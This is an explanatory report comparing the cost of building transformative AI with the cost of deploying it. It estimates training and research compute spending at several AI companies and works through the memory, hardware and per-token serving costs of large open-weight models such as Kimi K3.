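# The barriers to deploying transformative AI compared with building it, and who gains a reason to obtain and spread it

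## The question, and what an answer must contain

Transformative AI is possible future AI that would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it this way in 2016. The definition sets a high bar. Luke Muehlhauser, who adopted it in 2019, pointed out that the industrial revolution changed human power and well-being far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

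Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so someone has to build the system and someone, possibly someone else, has to put it to work on a scale large enough to matter. Both jobs take money, computer chips and skilled people. In December 2022 Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked how large the barrier to deploying transformative AI is compared with the barrier to training it. He asked this in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his series of posts on the making and spread of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, and of eight similar models.

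Nobody can price a system that does not exist, so Cottier studied the models of his day. He thought this worthwhile because the difficulty of building and using a model affects which actors (companies, governments, research groups, criminals, individuals) have an incentive to build one, obtain one that others have built, or deploy one. In his view, some of those actors then earn revenue or gain insight from the model, which makes them better able to build, obtain and spread transformative AI when it becomes possible.

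The comparison matters because it affects who has reason to obtain a finished model. If building is ruinously expensive and running is cheap, many actors who could never train a model have good reason to download, license or steal one, and a single leak could give many of them access. If running the model on a useful scale is the expensive part, a stolen copy is worth little to anyone without a data centre, and whoever owns the chips has the advantage.

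### The vocabulary

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for calculating with them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) states that weights change during the build phase and usually remain fixed after deployment. Building a model can therefore be separated from running it. The build produces a file, and anyone who has the file can use the model without repeating the work of building it.

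Inference is using a trained model to get outputs. Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and the time they spend calculating. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once.

Language models process text as tokens, which are common strings of characters, often shorter than a word. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 200 million tokens are roughly 150 million words. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

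The number of parameters matters here for a mundane reason, which is that they have to fit somewhere. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the rule: multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that each one occupies. In bytes,

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The best GPU for running it in 2022 held 80 gigabytes, so a user needed at least five. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. Moonshot stores them at about 4 bits each, so they fill 1.4 terabytes. Running the model takes more than that because it also needs working memory.

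Kimi K3 also shows why one parameter count is no longer enough to estimate the hardware a model needs. Its designers divided most of the network into 896 blocks, called experts, and only 16 of them work on any given token. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, under 4% of the total, and these are called the active parameters. Roughly, the total determines how much memory the owner needs, and the active parameters determine how much computation each token takes.

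### Building, access, running, deployment and diffusion

"Having" an AI model can mean at least five different things, and most confusion about barriers comes from switching between them without noticing.

Building, or development, is all the work that leads to a trained model. It includes experiments and failed runs as well as the training run that produces the released version.

Access is the ability to use a model, and it comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model that someone else hosts. Customers need no GPUs and hardly any expertise, but the host sets the terms and can watch what they do, cap the speed, forbid certain uses or end the service. Someone who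 holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model without the host's permission.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The release usually omits the training data and pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, so recipients can use the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

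Running a copy means operating one instance of a model on hardware one owns or rents. Deployment at scale means running enough copies, for enough users or tasks, to have a large effect. Diffusion is the spread of a model, or of the ability to make one, to more actors. A model's weights, code, datasets and underlying ideas can all spread.

Deployment and diffusion can each happen without the other. A chat service with a hundred million users is an enormous deployment with little diffusion, because the weights never leave the company's servers. If ten thousand people download a model and never run it, the model has diffused without being deployed.

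Kimi K3 illustrates the whole set. Moonshot AI built it and sells access through an API. In July 2026 the company also released the weights, a download of about 1.56 terabytes. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* warned that most readers could not run it on a MacBook. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for serving it in production, according to Thunder Compute, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. So the model has diffused to anyone with a large enough disk, but far fewer people can deploy it.

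### A barrier has several dimensions

Judging whether transformative AI is harder to build or to deploy requires comparing at least four things: the total cost, how much of that cost must be paid before anything works, how scarce the people who can do the job are, and whether the actor can get the chips at any price it can afford.

The rankings need not agree, as Cottier's change of mind illustrates. In 2022 he judged that even the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would probably cost much less than developing it. In February 2023 he withdrew that claim for the most commercially successful models, because he now thought companies use far more compute in total to deploy them than to develop them. Despite this reversal in total cost, he still regarded training as the greater barrier, because its compute tends to be up-front and all-or-nothing, whereas an actor can scale deployment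 quite smoothly.

The distinction is sound. A developer who runs out of money halfway through a training run has either nothing to sell or something much worse than planned. A company that serves customers can start with one rented server and pay for more out of what it earns. But deployment has a minimum size, which has risen as models have grown. Even one copy needs enough hardware to hold all the model's weights, which is expensive for a model like Kimi K3.

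Money also doesn't always buy chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) described a global GPU shortage that skewed who could acquire hardware, and noted that renting from a cloud provider is often easier than buying. The Rethink Priorities series found that access to compute was the main constraint on developers of GPT-3-like models, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. Compute and expertise can partly substitute for each other. A well-funded team can afford failed runs and wasteful training that a poorer team could not, and an exceptionally skilled team gets more out of the same chips.

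How hard a barrier is to overcome therefore depends on who faces it. A government may have the money but lack the engineers, whereas a gifted graduate student has the technical skill but not the money.

### What an assessment has to deliver

A useful answer to Cottier's question therefore needs more than a ratio of two costs. It needs:

- the cost of building the model, failed attempts included;
- the cost of running it, both for a single copy and for enough copies to matter;
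- the number and kind of people that each job takes, and how rare they are;
- the ways in which an actor can get a model without building it;
- the actors themselves, with their means and their motives;
- the direction in which all of this is moving.

The items depend on one another. A low running cost is of little use to an actor who can't get the weights, and an actor with both may still have no reason to deploy the model. Cottier allowed for this by requiring that the largest deployment worth considering be one that some actor could carry out and that would be worth the cost to that actor. The return need not be money, since a disinformation campaign may earn nothing and still achieve its political purpose.

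The last item needs separate attention because the two barriers are changing in different ways. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that costs have fallen most dramatically for inference on existing models, while the infrastructure for advanced training runs continues to concentrate. A comparison of the two barriers can therefore become badly wrong within a few years, even if only one of them has changed.

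### A free download is not a running model

The weights of an open model are free, but not everyone can use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue that releasing a component makes it available, but whether anyone can use it depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, for instance in the user's language).

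Their figures from early 2025 give an idea of the gap. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to run locally, even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, eight GPUs cost about $200,000, not counting servers, electricity or labor. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, the hardware started at $256,000. Renting avoids this outlay, so the purchase price alone overstates the barrier for someone who wants the model for an afternoon.

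Hardware barriers can also be overstated. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a model of about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The stored model is 337.6 gibibytes, some fourteen times the laptop's memory, so most of it has to stay on the disk at any moment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise describes the assumption that only large actors can make real use of open weights as eroding. Requirements such as "at least eight GPUs" apply to a particular way of running a model at a reasonable speed, and engineers keep finding other ways. A laptop owner still can't serve a million people, but far more people can run a copy of a model than can deploy it at scale, and the number who can run a copy is growing.

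### How far present models are a guide

The other tempting inference is from how today's models spread to how transformative ones will. Cottier relied on it, openly and with reservations, for three reasons. First, AI technology might keep spreading in broadly the same way until someone develops transformative AI, especially if that happens soon, say within ten years. Second, transformative systems, or parts of them, might resemble the best current language models. This is more likely if the scaling hypothesis, that essentially the present methods will produce transformative AI given enough compute and data, is true. Third, even if a great deal changes, knowing the history gives a better sense of what could happen.

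The second reason is the most important. If transformative systems are large neural networks whose weights stay fixed after training, they too will be expensive to build but copyable once built, and the same arithmetic of memory and tokens will apply to them. The third reason is true of nearly any technology and does not favour one answer over another.

But Cottier acknowledged several limitations. GPT-3-like models are a narrow domain, and in 2022 he thought they were far from transformative. He was generalising from a handful of cases, his estimates often spanned a factor of ten, and many of his main conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on evidence. When a reader asked how much depended on the choice of GPT-3, he guessed that if the case studies didn't generalise at all, his probabilities for the broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average. A claim he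 held at 70% could then drop to 50%.

Events since then give two more reasons for caution. GPT-3 uses all its weights for every token, while Kimi K3, released six years later, uses a small fraction of them, so the cost of holding a model relative to the cost of using it has already changed within a single family of technology. More seriously, the estimate Cottier had to correct in 2023 was about models that already existed, and he had underestimated how widely people would use them. The scale of use is even harder to judge for a technology defined by its enormous effect.

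The number of copies needed for such an effect depends on what the system does, and Cottier left open which applications would count as transformative. A system that made a few decisive scientific discoveries might need only a modest number of copies, while one that took over most office work would need a vast number running all day. We can therefore learn more from present models about the cost of one copy than about the cost of enough copies to have a transformative effect.

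## Estimating the cost of building the model

Most published training costs cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. An outsider can estimate the cost of that run from a few numbers. Companies usually spend more on the compute they use beforehand, for experiments, failed runs and models they never release, but this spending is harder to find out because they rarely disclose it. An estimate of the cost of building the model should include both.

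### From operations to dollars

Training consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The usual approximation for how many is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model like Kimi K3, the formula uses the number of active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, applies the formula this way and describes the result as an estimate, not a measured total.

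The next formula turns operations into chip-hours, and chip-hours into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the chip reaches in training, where it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Denain and Wu (2026) used this conversion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips.

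The formula can be applied to a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters and the 36 trillion training tokens reported for Alibaba's Qwen3. Because the token count comes from a different model, the result illustrates the method and does not estimate Moonshot's actual bill. Training would take 6 × 104 billion × 36 trillion, or about 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run would take 25 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $50 million. Ten thousand chips would need three and a half months.

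Denain and Wu use a range of 15% to 35% for utilisation in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and $1.50 to $3.00 for a chip-hour. The same run then costs:

| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $27 million | $36 million | $54 million |
| 25% | $38 million | $50 million | $76 million |
| 15% | $63 million | $84 million | $126 million |

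The most expensive case costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest for the same model. If the developer trains at lower numerical precision, using 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu raise the peak speed to 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which cuts the middle figure to about $33 million at the same utilisation.

Later stages of training can cost far more than their share of the operations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. Producing answers is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many operations as pre-training for the model in the example, then at $2 an hour it costs $6 million to $25 million using the first range and $13 million to $126 million using the second. The highest of these figures is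 more than twice the cost of all the pre-training.

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so the first formula usually can't be used for their models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, Epoch AI instead multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the hourly price per chip. Drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. The resulting cost ranges from $130 million, with all three inputs at their lowest, to $1.2 billion, with all three at their highest. The inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme, but estimates for even a well-studied training run can still differ widely.

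### What the final run leaves out

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute before their final training runs with what they spent on the runs themselves. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
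|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The authors estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs by applying the conversion above to the models each had released. Because companies pay for compute some months before a model comes out, they matched each period of spending with releases one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip price and any undisclosed training compute. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for every model, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions. This is the more cautious choice because it prevents errors in the estimates for different models from cancelling out.

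The OpenAI total is partly an assumption. Press reports of documents shown to investors gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Counting only $1 billion would raise the share of final runs to 12%, and assuming three years would lower it to 8%. The documents also dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last months of the year. None of this changes the finding that OpenAI spent most of its total research and training compute on something other than final runs.

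MiniMax's share is much less certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. The top of that range exceeds the central estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is a lower bound because the cost of the research behind Hailuo's final runs could not be subtracted along with the runs themselves.

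Z.ai's share may be too high for a different reason. The company owns and leases some hardware, but the $216 million covers only compute services bought from others. If Z.ai also ran experiments on its own machines, it spent more on research than the table shows.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle between experiments, and engineers lose time to failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run. Final runs must therefore account for a larger share of total operations than of total spending.

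Taken at face value, the shares mean that total research compute cost about ten times as much as final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and four times at MiniMax. At those ratios, a company that spent $50 million on a final run would spend $220 million to $530 million on research compute in total. But some of that money pays for basic research, unrelated products and future models, so the ratios are a better guide to what a company must spend to be in the business of building such models than to the cost of any one model.

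### The first builder and the follower

How much of the cost of exploration to include in an estimate depends on which developer the estimate is for. The first company to build a new kind of model has to discover what works and pay for failed experiments. A later one can read the papers, study how the finished model behaves, train on its outputs, or just be encouraged by knowing that such a model is possible. An estimate of what it takes to build transformative AI first therefore includes the whole research programme, while an estimate for a developer who has seen the first system can leave out some of that cost.

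The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a follower can plan a training run. A.X K2 is a Korean language model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, built under a government programme for "sovereign" AI. Its developers began with a fixed allowance of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, then used published scaling principles to choose a design that fitted. They also used other groups' results, including Moonshot's observations, to settle details of the architecture. The allowance comes to about 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost $2.6 million to $4.3 million at an assumed $3 to $5 an hour. This estimate covers only pre-training, so any experiments or later training stages would cost extra.

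Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers can skip exploration, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than companies at the frontier, which build the most capable models. MiniMax spent 22.6% on final runs, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai spent 12.3%, a share similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and even MiniMax is weak support because its figure depends heavily on one video model.

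The test also has a limitation that adding more companies wouldn't remove. It compares shares, and a follower might use its savings to run more experiments, which would leave its share unchanged. In absolute terms, Z.ai spent far less than OpenAI on research compute other than final runs, about $190 million against $4.5 billion. But Z.ai was not building the same models, so we can't read the difference as a saving.

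GPT-3 provides a cleaner comparison, because Meta set out to copy it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final run and $49 million on compute in total, including trial and error. For Meta's replica, OPT-175B, published two years later, he estimated $1.7 million and $6 million, so Meta's total was about an eighth of OpenAI's. The ratio of total cost to final-run cost fell only slightly, from about 4 to about 3.5. Both totals are estimates, so the similar ratios may partly reflect his assumptions. He attributed most of the fall in the cost of the final run to better chips. He also thought, with 90% confidence, that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the weights change) would save a replicator only 1% to 20% of the compute cost.

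So followers pay less, but there is little sign that they skip exploratory experiments. Until there is better data, it seems wise to multiply the cost of a follower's final training run by at least three or four to estimate the total, and to treat any estimate that covers only the final run as a minimum.

### From a GPT-3 replica to the models of 2026

Cottier compared the cost of deployment with what a follower would spend to build the model. His best guess was that the compute needed to develop a GPT-3 replica from scratch would cost $13 million, with a 90% interval of $4 million to $36 million. The final training run accounted for only about $2.6 million in his average case. Much of the range reflects differences between developers. He thought a leading laboratory with experience of very similar models could have completed the whole project by May 2022 for about $2 million, while four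 people with two years of relevant experience between them would have needed about $10 million. These figures are historical and don't indicate what a leading model costs today.

For closed frontier models, the best estimates still cover only the final training run. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a February 2026 report from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, cites Epoch AI's estimates of $218 million for xAI's Grok 3 and $334 million for GPT-4.5. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The figures in this series are based on hardware wear and energy, so a developer renting the same chips would probably pay more.

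Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the research programme around such runs. Epoch AI used projections reported in the press to estimate the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The projections seem to have been fairly accurate, since these figures total $6.8 billion and the company's prospectus later gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If Anthropic devoted a tenth of its research compute to final runs, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024, those runs cost about $400 million in 2025, spread over several models.

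Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this includes serving customers. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the final training run for a frontier model in 2026 costs several hundred million dollars, and possibly more than a billion for the largest. On the same estimate, the research programme that includes this run uses several billion dollars of compute a year. The programme's annual cost is the relevant figure for a company that wants to reach the frontier and stay there.

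Leading open-weight models cost much less to train. *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that training compute cost up to $35 million for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it describes as arguably the strongest open-weight model in February 2026, and about $12 million for DeepSeek V3.2. The Kimi figure is extrapolated from what DeepSeek disclosed about its own training. Kimi K3 followed in July and is considerably larger. If the token count borrowed for the worked example is about right, its pre-training cost between $27 million and $126 million at the prices and utilisation in the table. The research behind such a model adds to the cost. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million in a year, which suggests the scale on which smaller companies have operated.

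On these figures, the final training run of a closed flagship costs around ten times as much as that of a strong open-weight model. *AI's Never Just One Thing* says the reason is unclear, but suggests that closed developers spend more on training with data from their many users. Its companion article, *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026), objects to treating frontier costs as the cost of AI in general, because many useful models, for tasks such as reading documents or analysing genomes, cost between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of millions. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it hosts such models, but the argument holds for most of what organisations do with AI. It applies less to transformative AI, which seems more likely to appear first among the most expensive models.

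### Where the estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to report the cost of the last stage of development as the cost of the whole model. In 2025 DeepSeek's R1 became famous for being cheap, and a later peer-reviewed account put one part of its training at $294,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that this sum covers only reinforcement learning, one of the final stages. In a similar case, the press reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train. According to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

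The most extreme examples are small models built on other people's weights. Weibo reported spending $7,800 on the final training of VibeThinker, a model for coding and mathematics. *AI's Never Just One Thing* traces VibeThinker back through two earlier Alibaba models and estimates that the general-purpose base cost $410,000 and its adaptation to mathematics $25,000. Weibo needed only $7,800 of compute because Alibaba had paid for the earlier stages and released the resulting models. An actor without access to a suitable open-weight model would have to pay for all three stages.

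Mixing prices for rented and owned hardware can introduce an equally large error. An H100 bought for $25,000 and used continuously for four years costs about 71 cents an hour, against roughly $2 to rent. Servers, networking and electricity add to the owner's costs, but owning is still cheaper. Cottier assumed that owners pay 30% of the on-demand rental price. He therefore estimated that training a GPT-3 equivalent with the more efficient methods known at the end of 2022 would cost $0.29 million on owned hardware and $0.96 million on rented hardware, for the same number of operations.

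The purchase price of a cluster covers more use than a single training run. At $25,000 each, the 40,000 to 100,000 chips that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 would cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion, but training occupied them for only a few months of their working lives. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) therefore amortises the hardware, which means it charges a run only for the part of the chips' life that the run uses. Amortised cost is the right measure for a company that already owns a data centre or can use the chips for something else afterwards. A newcomer has to rent chips or find the whole purchase price in advance. Dividing the amortised cost of a final run by a research budget based on rental prices understates the final run's share.

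Company-wide figures can overstate or understate the cost of building a model. Compute-only estimates leave out salaries. Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, so the total would be 1.4 to 2 times the cost without staff. Arcee, an American start-up, said that its 400-billion-parameter Trinity-Large cost under $20 million, but that figure includes data and personnel, so it isn't directly comparable with the compute-only estimate for Kimi K2.5.

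Financial headlines can exaggerate the cost just as badly. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, driven mainly by the company's rising valuation. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, but this covered both training models and serving customers, and only the research part belongs in the cost of building.

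## Estimating the cost of running one copy

A developer pays for a training run once, but whoever runs the finished model pays for chips as long as it stays in use. Part of that cost is fixed, because even a single user needs enough memory to hold the whole model. The rest depends on how many tokens the chips produce while running, and that number can vary more than a hundredfold with the hardware, the software and how many people share the chips.

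### Fitting a model into memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights needed for it. A GPU can read its own memory hundreds of times faster than it can read from a disk. The weights can stay on the disk, as in the laptop demonstration described earlier, but every answer then takes much longer. An operator who wants a useful speed therefore needs enough GPU memory for all the weights, plus working memory for every conversation in progress.

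One example is BLOOM, a GPT-3-like model with 176 billion parameters that the open research collaboration BigScience released in July 2022. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 352 GB. The published file was listed at 329 GB, apparently in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger. A standard server with eight Nvidia A100 chips had 640 GB of GPU memory, so BLOOM left almost half of it free.

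Cottier found that such a server cost $10 an hour to rent with a three-month commitment, or $240 a day. He estimated that it could produce 200 million tokens a day, about 150 million words, if it ran continuously. That comes to $1.20 per million tokens. OpenAI charged $20 per million for GPT-3 at the time, so the same output from its API would have cost about $4,000. Renting was cheaper above 12 million tokens a day, or 6% of the server's estimated capacity. The comparison slightly favours BLOOM, since GPT-3 was probably the better model and Cottier calculated the server's output from a typical utilisation rate instead of measuring it.

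Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as BLOOM, but Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits instead of 16, so the file is only four to five times as large. The cloud company Hyperstack's guide, *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), puts the download at 1,560.94 GB, more than the 1.4 terabytes calculated earlier. Some of the excess comes from scaling factors, one for each group of 32 weights, which raise the average to about 4.25 bits per weight. The rest comes from parts that the model's configuration file lists as uncompressed, including the image encoder and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

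Working memory holds the model's record of each conversation, which in most language models grows with every token. Moonshot limited this growth by giving 69 of K3's 93 layers a record of fixed size, so only the other 24 store something new for each token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a technical account from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, reports that each chip in an eight-chip system stores about 54 MB per conversation plus 27 KB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 2.75 GB on each chip, and one at K3's limit of roughly a million tokens takes up 28 GB.

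Memory limits how many people can use a copy at once. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB. Splitting K3's weights across eight chips takes up 195 GB on each, leaving 93 GB per chip, enough for about 33 conversations of 100,000 tokens before any other overhead. Better software can raise the limit. Some layers store data for every token, and each chip normally holds all of that data. LMSYS fitted nearly eight times as many tokens into the same memory by dividing the data among eight chips.

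### The smallest set-up for Kimi K3

An eight-chip server of Nvidia's B200s, the generation before the B300, has 1,536 GB of memory. That is 25 GB less than K3's weights need, as the small hosting company Umans AI discovered when it set out to offer the model on the day of its release, an effort described in Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero*. The SGLang project's deployment guide for Moonshot AI's model lists the following minimum set-ups:

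| Chip | Memory per chip | Smallest set-up | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 chips in four servers | 2,560 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 chips in two servers | 2,256 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 chips in two servers | 3,072 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 chips in one server | 2,304 GB |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from another project that makes software for serving models, warns that K3 "can barely fit" even in one B300 server.

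Dividing the size of the weights by the memory of a chip gives only a lower bound on the number of chips needed. Twenty H100s have enough memory for K3's weights, but Hyperstack used 32. Hyperstack split every layer evenly among the chips, so the number of chips had to divide both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Sixteen divides both, but 16 chips have too little memory, and the next number that works is 32. Operators may also want more chips than the minimum. Nvidia's recipe for running Moonshot AI's model on H200s uses 32 for one copy, twice the number in the table.

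A small company or a determined individual could afford to rent the minimum hardware for an afternoon, but would need someone with the skills to set it up. GMI Cloud, a vendor that offers to host Moonshot AI's model on dedicated hardware, charges $2.60 an hour for an H200, so sixteen cost about $42 an hour or $1,000 a day. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, at a discounted rate that lets the vendor take the machines back when it needs them. At these prices, keeping one copy of K3 running costs four to six times as much as keeping one copy of BLOOM running did in 2022.

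### Why sharing a copy makes it cheaper

The cost of output follows from the hourly bill and the speed:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600).

Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations for K3. An H200 has about the same peak speed as the H800 in the training example, so sixteen H200s could produce 76,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. In a test that one user published on the download page for Moonshot AI's model, sixteen H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, about 0.02% of that maximum.

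The chips spend most of the remaining time fetching weights from memory, converting them to a format they can use and waiting for one another. Serving many requests together, called batching, spreads this overhead across more tokens, because the chips can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to every token that uses it. With 54 simultaneous requests, the same sixteen H200s produced 147 tokens a second in total, nearly nine times as many. The median time to complete a request rose from 28 to 60 seconds. At $2.60 per chip-hour, the cost fell from $688 to $79 per million tokens.

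K3's design probably explains part of why 54 requests brought a ninefold gain rather than one closer to 54-fold. If 54 tokens each picked their 16 experts at random, together they would need about 560 of the 896, so the chips would read far more weights than for a single token. Each expert serves several tokens at a time only when hundreds of requests run together. A model like K3 therefore needs little computation per token but many users to run efficiently, which favours big hosts over private owners.

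Fast links between chips matter because the chips work on each layer together. Each chip computes part of the result, and they must combine the parts before starting the next layer. They repeat this in all 93 of K3's layers for every token. LMSYS raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to about 113 tokens a second by improving the software. The largest share of the gain, nearly 28 tokens a second, came from faster communication between chips.

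Fast links also explain why Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, although the weights would fit on far fewer. Inference is more efficient on larger groups of closely linked chips.

Operators also benefit from using separate chips for the two phases of answering a request. Reading the prompt takes a lot of computation because the model can process many tokens at once, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chips can read their memory. When the same chips do both, the two phases interfere with each other. Umans AI assigned one B300 server to each phase. With 64 simultaneous requests, the pair produced 1,163 output tokens a second, and every user received at least 32 tokens a second once the answer had started.

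Techniques that speed up a single conversation can slow down a busy service. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. vLLM used it to raise K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, since the chips had spare computing power. When Umans AI tried a similar method with eight simultaneous requests on sixteen B200s, total output fell by 27%. The large model kept only about 1.2 tokens for every eight positions it checked, and the wasted checks took time away from other users. Umans AI expects the result to change once the software can skip unpromising predictions.

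Published speeds for the same model vary widely with the set-up. Umans AI measured about 23 output tokens a second per B200 and 69 per B300 when serving sixteen requests with long prompts. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per GPU with prompt processing and output generation separated, and the SGLang guide mentions about 3,000 in a 64-GPU test. The LMSYS and SGLang figures may include prompt tokens, and they come from conditions chosen for maximum throughput, so they are not directly comparable with Umans AI's. Any cost per token quoted for K3 therefore needs to be accompanied by the chip, the prompt length and the number of simultaneous users.

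### Owning, renting or paying for the API

An organisation that wants to use K3 can buy chips, rent them or pay a host by the token. This comparison assumes the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, a Chinese article on the cost of hosting K3, the columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated that the chips would cost at least $2.4 million (about 17 million yuan) to buy and would draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. That is at least $37,500 and about 700 watts per chip. Moonshot's launch post supports the number of chips but gives no price or power figure. The wattage matches an H100 or H200, while a B200 draws about 1,000 watts. The power estimate also leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling.

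Spread over four years, the purchase costs $600,000 a year. Running 45 kilowatts around the clock uses 394,000 kilowatt-hours, which adds about $39,000 at an assumed 10 cents each. The total is $639,000 a year. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens, so

break-even volume = $639,000 ÷ $15 per million = 43 billion output tokens a year.

Renting 64 chips raises the threshold:

| Way of getting 64 chips | Cost per year | Break-even output per year |
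|---|---|---|
| Buying, with electricity | $639,000 | 43 billion tokens |
| Renting H100s at $2.00 an hour | $1.12 million | 75 billion tokens |
| Renting H200s at $2.60 an hour | $1.46 million | 97 billion tokens |

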